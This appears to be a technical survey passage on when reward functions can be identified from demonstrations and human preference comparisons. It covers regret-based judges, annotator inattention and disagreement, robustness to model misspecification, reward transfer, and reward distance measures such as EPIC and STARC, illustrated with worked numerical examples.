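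The economist Charles Manski showed in 1975 how to estimate the weights on measured features without choosing a noise distribution. His method picks the weights that correctly predict the most choices. Suppose travellers split evenly between two trains when one is ten minutes slower and two pounds cheaper. Saving a minute is then worth 0.20 pounds to them, as long as the noise favours neither train. At least one feature, here the price, has to vary finely enough to find the even split. Halving the error takes about eight times as much data with this method, but only four times as much with a fitted logit model.

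All of this still assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, but a person with a systematic bias may not.

### Any reward fits some way of planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the link from reward to choice is known. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

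The paper's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. The table gives five explanations of an agent that always goes *long* and then chooses *finish*.

| Rewards for *short*, *long*, *finish*, *quit* | Planner |
|---|---|
| 2, 0, 6, 0 | Maximise the return |
| −2, 0, −6, 0 | Minimise the return |
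| 0, 1, 1, 0 | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| 0, −1, −1, 0 | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Go *long*, then *finish*, whatever the reward |

Watching the agent in more environments removed much of the earlier ambiguity, but it can't distinguish the first two rows, because an agent that maximises a reward and one that minimises its negative make the same choices in every environment.

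A machine that acts on the person's behalf can do very badly as a result. For any policy the machine might follow, its shortfalls from the best possible return under a reward $R$ and under $-R$ add up to the difference between the best and worst returns under $R$, because the policy's own return cancels. So under one of the two rewards, the machine falls short by at least half that difference. In the two-route task, a machine that always goes *short* gets 1 less than the best return under the original reward and 2 less under its negative.

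Choosing the simplest explanation of a policy does not reliably identify the true planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that generates them. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last three rows of the table are close to that minimum, because a few lines of code can build each of them from the policy. Negating both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so the true pair and its negative are about equally complex.

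They then conjecture, with supporting examples, that an explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the policy. It has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies, for instance why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

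The proofs about simplicity hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. This constant matters because a simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of code. If negation adds ten bits, the prior favours the original pair by about a thousand to one. But in a language where minimising is the basic operation, the prior could favour the negated pair instead, and we can't determine from the person's behaviour which language to use.

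### Assumptions and evidence that break the tie

The theorem allows every conceivable planner, including planners that ignore the reward. If we allow only logit planners with an unknown positive inverse temperature, the negated pair is ruled out and the earlier results hold again, with the reward's scale undetermined. So the argument shows that an observer needs some assumption from outside the behaviour, but not that the assumption must be strong. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and call such premises normative assumptions. They note that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, which must mean that they share some of these assumptions.

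Their poker example shows how much other evidence can help. Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and be calling because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and believe from his confidence that his hand is even stronger. If we could inspect the procedure in her head, we might see which of these she computed, but only if we already knew what its parts represented. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards.

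That second test works if Alice uses the same planner in both games. The same idea applies to the two-route agent. If we assume that it prefers more money and it chooses ten pounds over five, we can rule out a planner that always minimises reward. To rule out a planner that ignores the future, we would also need a task with a known delayed reward.

Researchers have tried both routes. Evans and colleagues infer preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sightedness. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, either using tasks with known rewards or assuming people are close to noisily rational, but according to Skalse and Abate they ran into significant practical difficulties. It is possible in principle to choose between planner-reward pairs that explain the same behavior, but a method still has to estimate the planner accurately enough for the reward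 to be useful.

### Summed reward or regret

Human judges raise a narrower version of this problem. The standard model assumes that they add up the rewards in each clip, but they may instead judge how good the decisions were. Knox and colleagues model this with regret, the total by which the actions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. In a deterministic task without discounting, it equals

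$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \big(\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(s_n)\big)$$

where $s_0$ and $s_n$ are the first and last states. The judge tends to prefer the segment with less regret, with logit noise.

In the two-route task, a judge who adds up rewards prefers the single step *long* to the single step *short* 11.9 percent of the time. A judge who goes by regret prefers *long* 73.1 percent of the time, because *long* has no regret and *short* has a regret of 1. The two judges agree on full trajectories from Start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that this holds in deterministic environments whenever the two trajectories have the same start and end states.

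To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a delivery van across a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost one or two dollars, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts, practised driving, and then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of path segments. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

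They scored each model by its average log loss on preferences not used for fitting, where lower is better. Random guessing scores 0.69, which corresponds to a typical probability of 50 percent for the answer people actually chose. Summed reward scored 0.62 (54 percent) and regret scored 0.57 (57 percent). Regret predicted the answers better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which summed reward can't explain.

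Rewards learned with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when training sets were small, at roughly 20 to 90 preferences. With about 180 or more, the rewards from both models always did. However, the participants had learned the true rewards beforehand and could see the whole map. People judging a less familiar task may be worse at recognising a good decision.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always identify the optimal policies, even if the judge makes no mistakes and the observer doesn't know the discount factor. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the segments the judge ranks highest show which actions are optimal. Comparisons by summed reward don't always identify the optimal policies, as the examples with noiseless judges and clips of equal length showed.

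Comparisons based on regret provide less information about the rewards of individual steps, though. With logit noise and a known inverse temperature, comparing single steps by regret identifies every action's advantage but not the value of any state, just as noisy demonstrations do.

### What happens when the learner assumes the wrong one

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that assumes people judge by summed reward when they actually judge by regret. The learner treats each action's advantage as its reward. This advantage is the original reward shaped with the optimal values, so the best route stays the same. That may be why the standard method often works even though it fits people's judgements poorly.

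The learned advantage of the best action in every state must be zero. Otherwise the errors add up over a run and can change the best route, as adding a constant to every reward did. Knox and colleagues recommend taking the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. A constant error doesn't change which action that is.

A learner that assumes choices reflect regret can also infer the wrong reward if the judge is mistaken about the environment. *SP3O* objects that the regret model requires evaluators to know the advantages or be able to estimate them. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A judge who wrongly believes that the left edge wraps around to the right may approve when the robot heads left, away from the treasure. A learner that has the correct map and assumes the judge has it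 too would conclude that something on the left is rewarding.

Their alternative model scores a segment by adding its rewards to the judge's estimate of the reward that will follow. The learner fits the rewards and these estimates separately, so the judge's mistake about the edge produces a high estimate for the left side without distorting the learned reward. Under their axioms, a reward learned this way ranks complete futures as the judge would, even if the judge's beliefs are false. The model also covers judges who only add up the rewards in a segment, since their estimates are all zero.

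Separating goals from beliefs in this way depends on which segments people compare. Suppose a judge sees only segments that begin at Start. A reward of 0 for *long* with an estimate of 6 for Middle gives the same score as a reward of 2 with an estimate of 2, because both make *long* worth 3. This is potential shaping again, with the change in the judge's estimate offsetting the change in reward. Telling the two apart requires the judge to also compare segments that begin in different states.

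Language models that reason in steps raise the same issue. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished work by imagining how it will continue, while the sum of rewards includes only the steps completed so far.

A researcher can also try to make people follow the model that the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed participants either the summed reward or the regret of each segment, without telling them to use it. Each group's choices followed the displayed quantity more closely than a control group's did. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked, with ten people in each group. The effect of training carried over to a different game only for summed reward, perhaps because regret is more tiring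 to work out. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not in others.

So the choice model depends partly on the interface. Participants trained to judge by summed reward followed that model more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train a system.

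### Differences that people fail to notice

Annotators may also miss important flaws. For example, a language model's fluent answer can contain a serious error that takes ten minutes to find. If most annotators don't look for it, the answer will win about half its comparisons with a correct one, and the Bradley-Terry model will assign the two answers about the same reward.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds that an annotator prefers one answer to another as

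$$\ell = \eta + b\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that a careful annotator would find, $b$ measures how much attention the pair gets, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first answer. All three can differ from pair to pair. If A beats B 73.1 percent of the time, the log-odds are 1. A difference of 1 with full attention ($b = 1$) fits, and so does a difference of 10 with a tenth of the attention. So does a difference of −1, in favour of B, with full attention and a default of 2 towards A.

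Xing proves that any rewards fit the comparisons if the defaults are free. This result is the counterpart, for judges, of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If there are no defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair will fit, so the comparisons identify only the direction of each preference.

Better experiments can remove the need for some default assumptions. If annotators choose A 88.1 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, the log-odds are 2 and 0. Averaging them gives 1 and removes the effect of position. Changing the order doesn't remove a preference for long or confident answers, because those qualities stay with the answer in either position. Halving annotators' attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which of two close answers is better.

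Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see than the other two differences. At one noise level, A beats B 59.9 percent of the time, A beats C 59.9 percent, and B beats C 88.1 percent. The option with the higher reward wins most of the comparisons in every pair, but the fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks B first.

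This happens because the best fit matches each option's total number of wins, so when every pair is compared equally often, the option with the highest average win rate gets the highest score. B wins 64.1 percent of its comparisons and A wins 59.9 percent, because B's wide margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

Xing also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and found more circular preferences than chance would produce. No single reward function can represent them. Uneven attention is one possible cause, but disagreement among voters would have the same effect.

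### Annotators with different preferences

Suppose that 48 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, 12 percent rank them A, C, B, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and that none makes a mistake. In their pooled comparisons, A beats B 60 percent of the time, A beats C 60 percent, and B beats C 88 percent. These are almost exactly the win rates from the example about attention. The fitted model again puts B first, although most annotators rank A first. If C were left out, the model would put A first.

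*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, in general, when annotators differ in ways the learner can't see, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The rule is defensible, but developers who think they are measuring a single reward are using it without having chosen it.

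The Borda count can also differ from the ranking by average utility, which pooled choices may not identify at all. Suppose 60 percent of people always choose A over B and 40 percent always choose B. If the first group gains 1 from A and the second gains 10 from B, then B has the higher average utility, by 3.4. If the first group gains 10 and the second gains 1, the choices are the same, but A has the higher average utility, by 5.6.

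If we recorded who gave each answer and had enough comparisons from each person, we could see that the annotators fall into groups and tell disagreement from inattention. Their utilities would still lack a common unit, as with the careful and hurried raters, so we would need another assumption to add them up.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer and treating a wide range as a sign of disagreement or some other hidden factor. They report that this made chatbots significantly less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Two fixed standards, as in later work by Fang and colleagues, would put these ranges on a common scale.

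### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

No choice model will be exactly right, so it matters which errors do little harm. Skalse and Abate answer this for the standard models of demonstrations. They suppose that a learner assumes one model while the data come from another, and ask whether every reward the learner might return ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A weaker test is whether every such reward has the same optimal policies as the true one.

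For Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised agents, the learner can still recover the true order if it has the wrong temperature, but not if it makes any other kind of error. A wrong temperature multiplies every reward by a positive number, which does not change the order. If the learner assumes that the agent is optimal, no error is safe under either test.

The Boltzmann-rational model passes the weaker test much more easily. It passes whenever the real agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the optimal ones most often, whatever the shape of the noise. Suppose an agent in the two-route task has normal noise and takes *long* 84.1 percent of the time. A learner that assumes logit noise would put the gap at Start at 1.67 instead of 1, and the gap at Middle at about 21 instead of 6. The learner would still choose the right route. But it would rank always going *short* above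 a policy that goes *long* and then finishes three times out of four, although the second policy has the higher return (2.25 against 2).

Even a tiny error about the discount factor fails both tests. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent has the original rewards and a discount factor of 0.5, but the learner believes the factor is 0.49. Rewards of 2 for *short*, 98.06 for *long*, −194 for *finish* and −200 for *quit* fit the agent's behaviour perfectly. Under the learner's discount factor, *long* then *finish* is worth 3, which is the correct value. Under the true factor of 0.5, it is worth 1.06, so *short* becomes the better route.

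A wrong transition model does similar damage through successor redistribution. If a learner believes that a gamble pays off half the time, it treats rewards of 1,002 for winning and −998 for losing as equivalent to a certain reward of 2. If the true chance of winning is 49 percent, the gamble is worth −18 on average.

Skalse and Abate also measure how wrong the inferred reward function can be, using a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank policies the same way and at most 1. Even a tiny error in the discount factor or transition model can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more, which they describe as very large. These are worst cases, and they can require unusually large rewards. With a discount factor of 0.49, for example, the wrong route beats the right one only if some rewards are around a hundred or more, in a task where the true rewards never exceed 6. A learner that penalised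 large rewards would be unlikely to return such values.

They prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy. If an agent's rewards are a thousandth of the original ones, it takes *long* 50.025 percent of the time, and a sampling error of 0.03 percentage points can reverse the inferred preference. They point out that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, and that ruling those out may be reasonable.

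People may depart from the standard models by more than these small amounts. The models assume a constant discount factor and indifference to risk, but much behavioural research finds that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Experiments are somewhat more encouraging than the worst cases. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested several models of human bias and confirmed that the wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

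## Which uses of a learned reward the missing information affects

Even with the right choice model and unlimited data, many reward functions usually fit. This does no harm if they all give the same answer for the intended use. Noisy demonstrations in the two-route task can't show whether the reward comes from setting out or from arriving, but someone who only wants to find the best route doesn't need to know.

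Rawat and Rust observe that machine learning researchers mostly want rewards for training agents. The largest published application they know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its route recommendations were 16 to 24 percent better on a measure of overall quality. Economists more often want to predict how people would respond to an unprecedented change. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over time, so past data don't show directly what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict that a lower tax on new cars and a higher fuel tax would leave most Danes better off.

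### Choosing a policy in the same environment

Finding an optimal policy for the environment that produced the data requires little information about the reward. Optimal behaviour depends on few features of the reward, so recordings of it reveal little about the reward. For the same reason, almost every other data source contains enough information to find an optimal policy.

Skalse and colleagues point out that noiseless comparisons are an exception in environments where outcomes depend on chance. These comparisons show only the order of the outcomes, so they can't show whether a win of 9 or 11 is worth risking a loss of 10.

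Knowing the optimal policy may not be enough if the agent can't carry it out. Suppose a robot in the two-route task manages to finish from Middle only half the time. Under the original reward, the long route is then worth 1.5 and *short* is worth 2, so the robot should go *short*. If the learned reward for *finish* is 100 instead of 6, the long route is worth 25, so the robot would take it instead. Yet both rewards have the same optimal policy for a robot that can finish reliably. Skalse and colleagues similarly suggest preserving the order of all policies, because training algorithms often stop at a policy that is not optimal.

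The table compares three uses of a learned reward. The last column applies when the change of environment makes no new steps reachable and rewards may depend on the next state.

| Data source | Best policy, same environment | Order of all policies, same environment | Best policy, new transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit comparisons of full trajectories, or comparisons of lotteries over them | Enough | Enough | Enough |
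| Noisy demonstrations | Enough | Enough | Not enough |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | Enough if outcomes are certain | Not enough | Not enough |
| Optimal demonstrations | Enough | Not enough | Not enough |

### Moving the reward to a new environment

Suppose an observer learns a reward in the original two-route task and uses it in the second version, where *long* reaches Middle only half the time. Under the original reward, *long* is now worth $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 6 = 1.5$ and *short* is worth 2, so *short* is better.

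The reward with a potential of 4 at Middle, which gives 2 for *long* and 2 for *finish*, fitted the demonstrations equally well. If the learner assigns the 2 for *long* to the state and action alone, the agent receives it wherever *long* leads, so *long* is worth $2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 2.5$ and looks better than *short*. An agent trained on this reward would take the long route and get a quarter less return than it could have.

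Shaping that depends on the next state would not have caused this problem. But in the original task, *long* never led directly to the end, so no recording shows how much that step is worth.

The reward shaped with the optimal values transfers even worse. It gives −1 for *short* and 0 for *long* and *finish*, so an agent that maximises it would choose *long* even if *long* never reached Middle.

Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger negative result, Theorem 4.2, for rewards that may vary with the next state. The theorem covers any true reward and any two sets of transition probabilities, one for training and one for later use. Whatever numbers are chosen for the states and actions whose transition probabilities differ between the two, some successor redistribution of the true reward has those numbers as its average rewards in the new environment and the same averages as the true reward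 in training.

For example, let *long* reach Middle 50 percent of the time in training and 60 percent later. Call the learned reward for *long* $x$ when it reaches Middle and $y$ when it ends the task. The true reward is 0 in both cases, so the two conditions for a later average of $L$ are

$$0.5x + 0.5y = 0, \qquad 0.6x + 0.4y = L$$

The solution is $x = 5L$ and $y = -5L$. With rewards of 50 and −50, the average is 10 and the agent always goes *long*, while with rewards of −50 and 50, the average is −10 and it never does. The general proof works the same way, since two different probability distributions over next states are never multiples of each other and the two equations therefore always have a common solution.

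If the later probability were 51 percent, an average of 10 would require rewards of 500 and −500, which a penalty on large rewards would tend to rule out.

The theorem covers every data source that can be computed from action values, including optimal and noisy demonstrations, but not logit comparisons of full trajectories. Those comparisons determine the rewards of reachable steps up to potential shaping, which, whatever the transition probabilities, doesn't change which policies are optimal. But if the agent can reach states in the new environment that it could never reach before, the rewards there depend entirely on how the learning program generalises.

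If the reward depends only on the state and action, successor redistribution is no longer possible and Theorem 4.2 no longer applies. Transfer can still fail, as the extra 2 for *long* showed. Skalse and colleagues add that restricting the reward this way is an assumption about the person. A modeller can always rewrite a reward that depends on the next state into this form by adding auxiliary states, but an observer may have no data about those states.

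### Rewards on states alone, and a disabled ant

A stricter restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) built a method around this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, while the learner trains to make its steps look like the expert's. Without further structure, the discriminator's score for an action ends up as the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking it, which is the trivial reward that only restates the behaviour.

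Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The second network, $h$, can absorb the shaping and leave the reward in $g$. They show that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant, and $h$ recovers the optimal value function, if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. The environment must also link all the states, a condition that Cao and colleagues later found unclearly stated. When these assumptions hold, the learned reward produces the right behaviour under any transition probabilities.

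Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state if it works under all transition probabilities. This holds for rewards on states and actions. It is too strong for rewards that can also depend on the next state, because adding potential shaping to a state-only reward gives another reward that works under all transition probabilities.

The first test of the method used small random tasks with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, which still produced optimal behaviour when the transition probabilities changed. A version with rewards on states and actions recovered a shaped reward instead, which produced behaviour little better than random in the new task.

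In the best-known experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" demonstrated running forwards. Fu and colleagues then disabled and shrank two of its front legs, so it needed a different gait. Copying the old behaviour was useless, but a reward for moving forwards could still guide new training. The table gives the average score over five runs.

| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward, with new training | 315.5 |
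| The learned state-only reward, with new training | 130.3 |
| An earlier adversarial method's state-only reward, with new training | −43.4 |
| A policy imitated from the healthy ant | −58.8 |

With the learned state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. This is a success for transfer, since the imitated policy didn't move forwards at all. But the ant's score was only 41 percent of the score with the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show that the method recovered the true reward.

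Restricting the reward to states may be part of the reason. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that rewards for walking and running usually include a penalty for large movements, which a state-only reward can't represent. Fu and colleagues' tests without transfer are consistent with this. On a simulated running cheetah, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the version that could also use actions scored 1,839.8. On the healthy ant, the scores were 1,089.3 and 1,238.6.

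Later methods with state-only rewards did only slightly better on the disabled ant. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, report scores of 141.1 for their own method and 145.5 for a version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Their reimplementation of the adversarial method performed poorly on the healthy ant even after extensive tuning. The identifiability theorem describes the reward that a perfectly trained network would learn, but adversarial training may not learn that reward in practice.

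### Predicting responses without knowing the reward

Economists can sometimes predict how people would respond to a counterfactual (a hypothetical change, such as a new subsidy) without recovering the reward. The data identify the response if every reward that fits the observed choices predicts the same one. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions meet this condition.

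They assume a known discount factor and noise distribution, and rewards on states and actions. Noisy choices then leave one number free per state, which Kalouptsidi and colleagues take to be the reward of a reference action $J$. Let $r_a$ be the list of rewards for action $a$, one for each state, and let $T_a$ be the matrix of its transition probabilities. Every reward function that fits satisfies

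$$r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, \qquad A_a = (I-\gamma T_a)(I-\gamma T_J)^{-1}$$

The analyst can calculate $A_a$ and $b_a$ from the data, but $r_J$ could be anything. Now suppose the counterfactual changes each action's rewards to $H_a r_a + g_a$, where $H_a$ is a known matrix and $g_a$ a list of known amounts. It may also change the transition probabilities, which turns $A_a$ into $\tilde A_a$. The data identify the new behaviour exactly when

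$$H_a A_a = \tilde A_a H_J \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ other than } J$$

The amounts $g_a$ don't appear in this condition. If the only change is to add known amounts to the rewards, each $H_a$ is the identity matrix and $\tilde A_a = A_a$, so the condition always holds. This is because the analyst can already infer from choices the difference in discounted value between always taking one action and always taking another, and can calculate how much a known subsidy changes that difference.

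A percentage change is different because its effect depends on the level of the reward. In the two-route task, the original reward function gives *long* a reward of 0, so doubling it changes nothing, and the noisy agent still takes *long* with probability 0.731. Under the reward function with a potential of 4 at Middle, doubling raises the reward for *long* from 2 to 4 and the probability to 0.953. Adding 1 to the reward for *long* would instead raise the probability to 0.881 under both reward functions.

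An analyst can still predict behaviour after multiplying every reward by the same number, or after removing an action without changing where the others lead. If *finish* became unavailable, every reward that fits the noisy demonstrations would imply a probability of 0.119 that the agent takes *long*. With optimal demonstrations, the analyst couldn't even tell which route would be better. The analyst can predict the response to an added action only if its rewards and transition probabilities are suitable combinations of those of existing actions.

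Changes in transition probabilities generally fail the condition, as the two-route example did. With assumptions about the form of the reward, the analyst can still predict the agent's response to some of these changes. Suppose the analyst knows the part of the reward that depends on outside conditions, such as a firm's revenue at each level of demand, and the agent's actions don't affect those conditions. The analyst can then predict how the agent would respond to a change in how the conditions evolve.

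#### A firm that enters and leaves a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the results with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate. It pays an entry cost to start and a fixed cost while it operates, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Demand can be high, medium or low. The analyst knows the firm's operating profits before fixed costs and observes its choices, but can't determine all three of the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value.

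Researchers usually set the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Both conventions reproduce the firm's behaviour exactly, and the table shows the effect of a subsidy predicted under each. The probabilities and gains are for a firm outside the market when demand is medium.

| | True values | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
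| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Probability of entry now | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Probability with a subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Probability if entry costs fall by 10% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Gain in firm's value from a subsidy of 0.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Gain if entry costs fall by 10% | 5.4 | −0.3 | 88.8 |

In the true model, a 10 percent cut in the entry cost equals a subsidy of 0.9. Setting the scrap value to zero makes entry less attractive, so the estimated entry cost must be negative to explain how often firms enter. A negative entry cost is a payment to the firm, so cutting it by 10 percent acts as a tax. Setting the fixed cost to zero instead makes the estimated entry cost and scrap value both very large. The same percentage cut then makes it profitable to enter and leave repeatedly, and the predicted probability that an operating firm stays in the market at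 medium demand falls from 80.9 percent to 0.4 percent, instead of the true 69.6 percent.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also changed how demand evolves, making each level equally likely in the next period. All three versions predicted an entry probability of 87.0 percent, because the analyst knows operating profits and the firm doesn't influence demand. But when they gave the firm the entry cost of a second, more profitable market, the predictions differed again. The true entry probability was 95.1 percent, and the two conventions gave 90.8 percent and practically 100 percent.

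#### American farmland

The second application uses data on fields in 515 American counties from 2010 to 2013, with records from 2008 for 132 of them. Each year an owner decides whether to plant crops. The reward depends on crop returns and on the cost of changing the land's use, which varies with how long the field has been out of crops.

Choices alone don't identify these costs. One version of the model, following earlier work by Scott, sets them to zero whenever the owner doesn't plant. The other uses resale prices of farmland to measure what the land is worth to its owner. These prices serve as an anchor, but using them requires assumptions about how the land market works. With the prices, Kalouptsidi and colleagues statistically rejected the assumption that the costs are zero when the owner doesn't plant.

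Both versions predict that a lasting 10 percent rise in crop returns would increase cropland by a little under 6 percent in the long run (an elasticity of 0.57). The unknown switching costs don't affect this prediction because owners' choices identify how they respond to returns.

The two versions of the model give opposite predictions for a change that resembles a fertiliser tax. Leaving land fallow restores nutrients, so the simulated tax raises the cost of replanting by a tenth of what a fallow year saves. With resale prices, planting costs 1,229 dollars an acre straight after a crop and 1,119 after a fallow year, a saving of 110 dollars, and the model predicts less cropland. With the zero restriction, the figures are 722 and 2,584 dollars. A fallow year then appears to make planting more expensive, so the tax acts as a subsidy and the model predicts 32 percent more cropland, twice the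 size of the fall predicted with resale prices.

### Welfare and the value of other policies

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the data can identify an agent's new behaviour without identifying the change in the agent's welfare, meaning its expected value. Correctly predicting what people will do is therefore not always enough to tell whether they will be better off.

Adding a known amount is again safe. If a subsidy adds 1 to the reward for *long* in the two-route task, the value of Start rises by

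$$\log(0.269 + 0.731\,e^{1}) = 0.81$$

The formula contains only the current choice probabilities and the subsidy, so every reward that fits the data gives the same gain, measured in units of noise.

If we double every reward, all the rewards that fit predict that the noisy agent will take *long* more often, with probability 0.881. The value of Start rises by 2.81 under the original reward but falls by 0.50 under the trivial one. The identical predictions of behaviour therefore don't show whether the agent gains or loses.

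Van der Laan and colleagues (2026) prove that the trivial reward gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies in the environment where the analyst observed the behaviour. In the two-route task, it gives *short* a return of −1.314 and *long* then *finish* a return of −0.314. The true returns are 2 and 3, which also differ by 1. An analyst can therefore assess whether a different way of treating patients would serve the doctors' apparent goals better than current practice, without deciding how much each treatment is worth in itself.

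The result depends on the transition probabilities staying the same. If *long* stopped reaching Middle, the trivial reward would still favour it.

Van der Laan and colleagues also provide confidence intervals for such comparisons, which flexible machine learning methods had generally lacked. Their theory requires the agent to take every action with a probability above some positive minimum. When an action is very rare, its log-probability is hard to estimate, and so is the value of any policy that uses it often.

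The total return of a single policy still requires a normalisation. *Short* is worth 2 under one reward that fits the data and −1.314 under another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) suggests taking the normalisation from outcome data where such data exist. In medicine, historical records of how patients fared under standard care could fix the average reward in each state. The totals would then have a meaningful zero, provided the recorded outcomes measure what the doctors were trying to achieve.

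### Measuring the distance between two rewards

These results classify differences between rewards as harmless or harmful, but a harmful difference can be negligibly small. Comparing the rewards' numerical values doesn't measure the harmful difference, because a large potential can give two equivalent rewards very different values. Researchers have therefore designed distances that ignore harmless differences.

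Gleave and colleagues (2020) introduced one called EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first replaces each reward with a standard version that is the same for all its potential shapings. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of steps. The distance is

$$\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is the true one, even under different transition probabilities. The limit is only as good as the chosen distribution's coverage of the steps that the agent will take.

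*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of distances between rewards in a single environment that ignore successor redistribution as well as potential shaping. In one version, the analyst picks a reference policy $\pi$ and replaces each reward with the list of values $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which removes the effects of both. Dividing each list by its Euclidean norm removes the scale. Half the Euclidean distance between the two resulting lists is a number from 0 to 1, and it is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies the same way.

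The table applies this to the two-route task, with a reference policy that tosses a coin in each state. The last column gives the most that someone could lose by using the other reward to choose between two policies.

| Reward compared with the original | Distance | Return lost by its optimal policy | Greatest loss in choosing between two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential of 4 at Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
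| 3 subtracted from every reward | 0.12 | 1 | 1.29 |
| *Finish* raised to 100 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.88 |
| Every reward negated | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Of the two middle rows, raising *finish* to 100 gives the larger distance, although it leaves the best route unchanged and subtracting 3 changes it. The distance tracks the values in the last column. With *finish* at 100, someone would rate a policy that goes *long* and finishes 4 percent of the time at least as highly as one that always goes *short*, though the first has a true return of 0.12 and the second has a true return of 2. So a small distance guarantees a small loss for any choice of policy, but a larger distance may be harmless for a particular use.

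STARC's guarantee also applies to only one set of transition probabilities. The distance between the original reward and the shaped reward attached to states and actions is 0 in the original task, but 0.08 when *long* reaches Middle half the time, which is enough to reverse the best route. EPIC can detect this difference in advance if its distribution of steps includes *long* leading straight to the end, but it also counts differences that would never matter in the original task.

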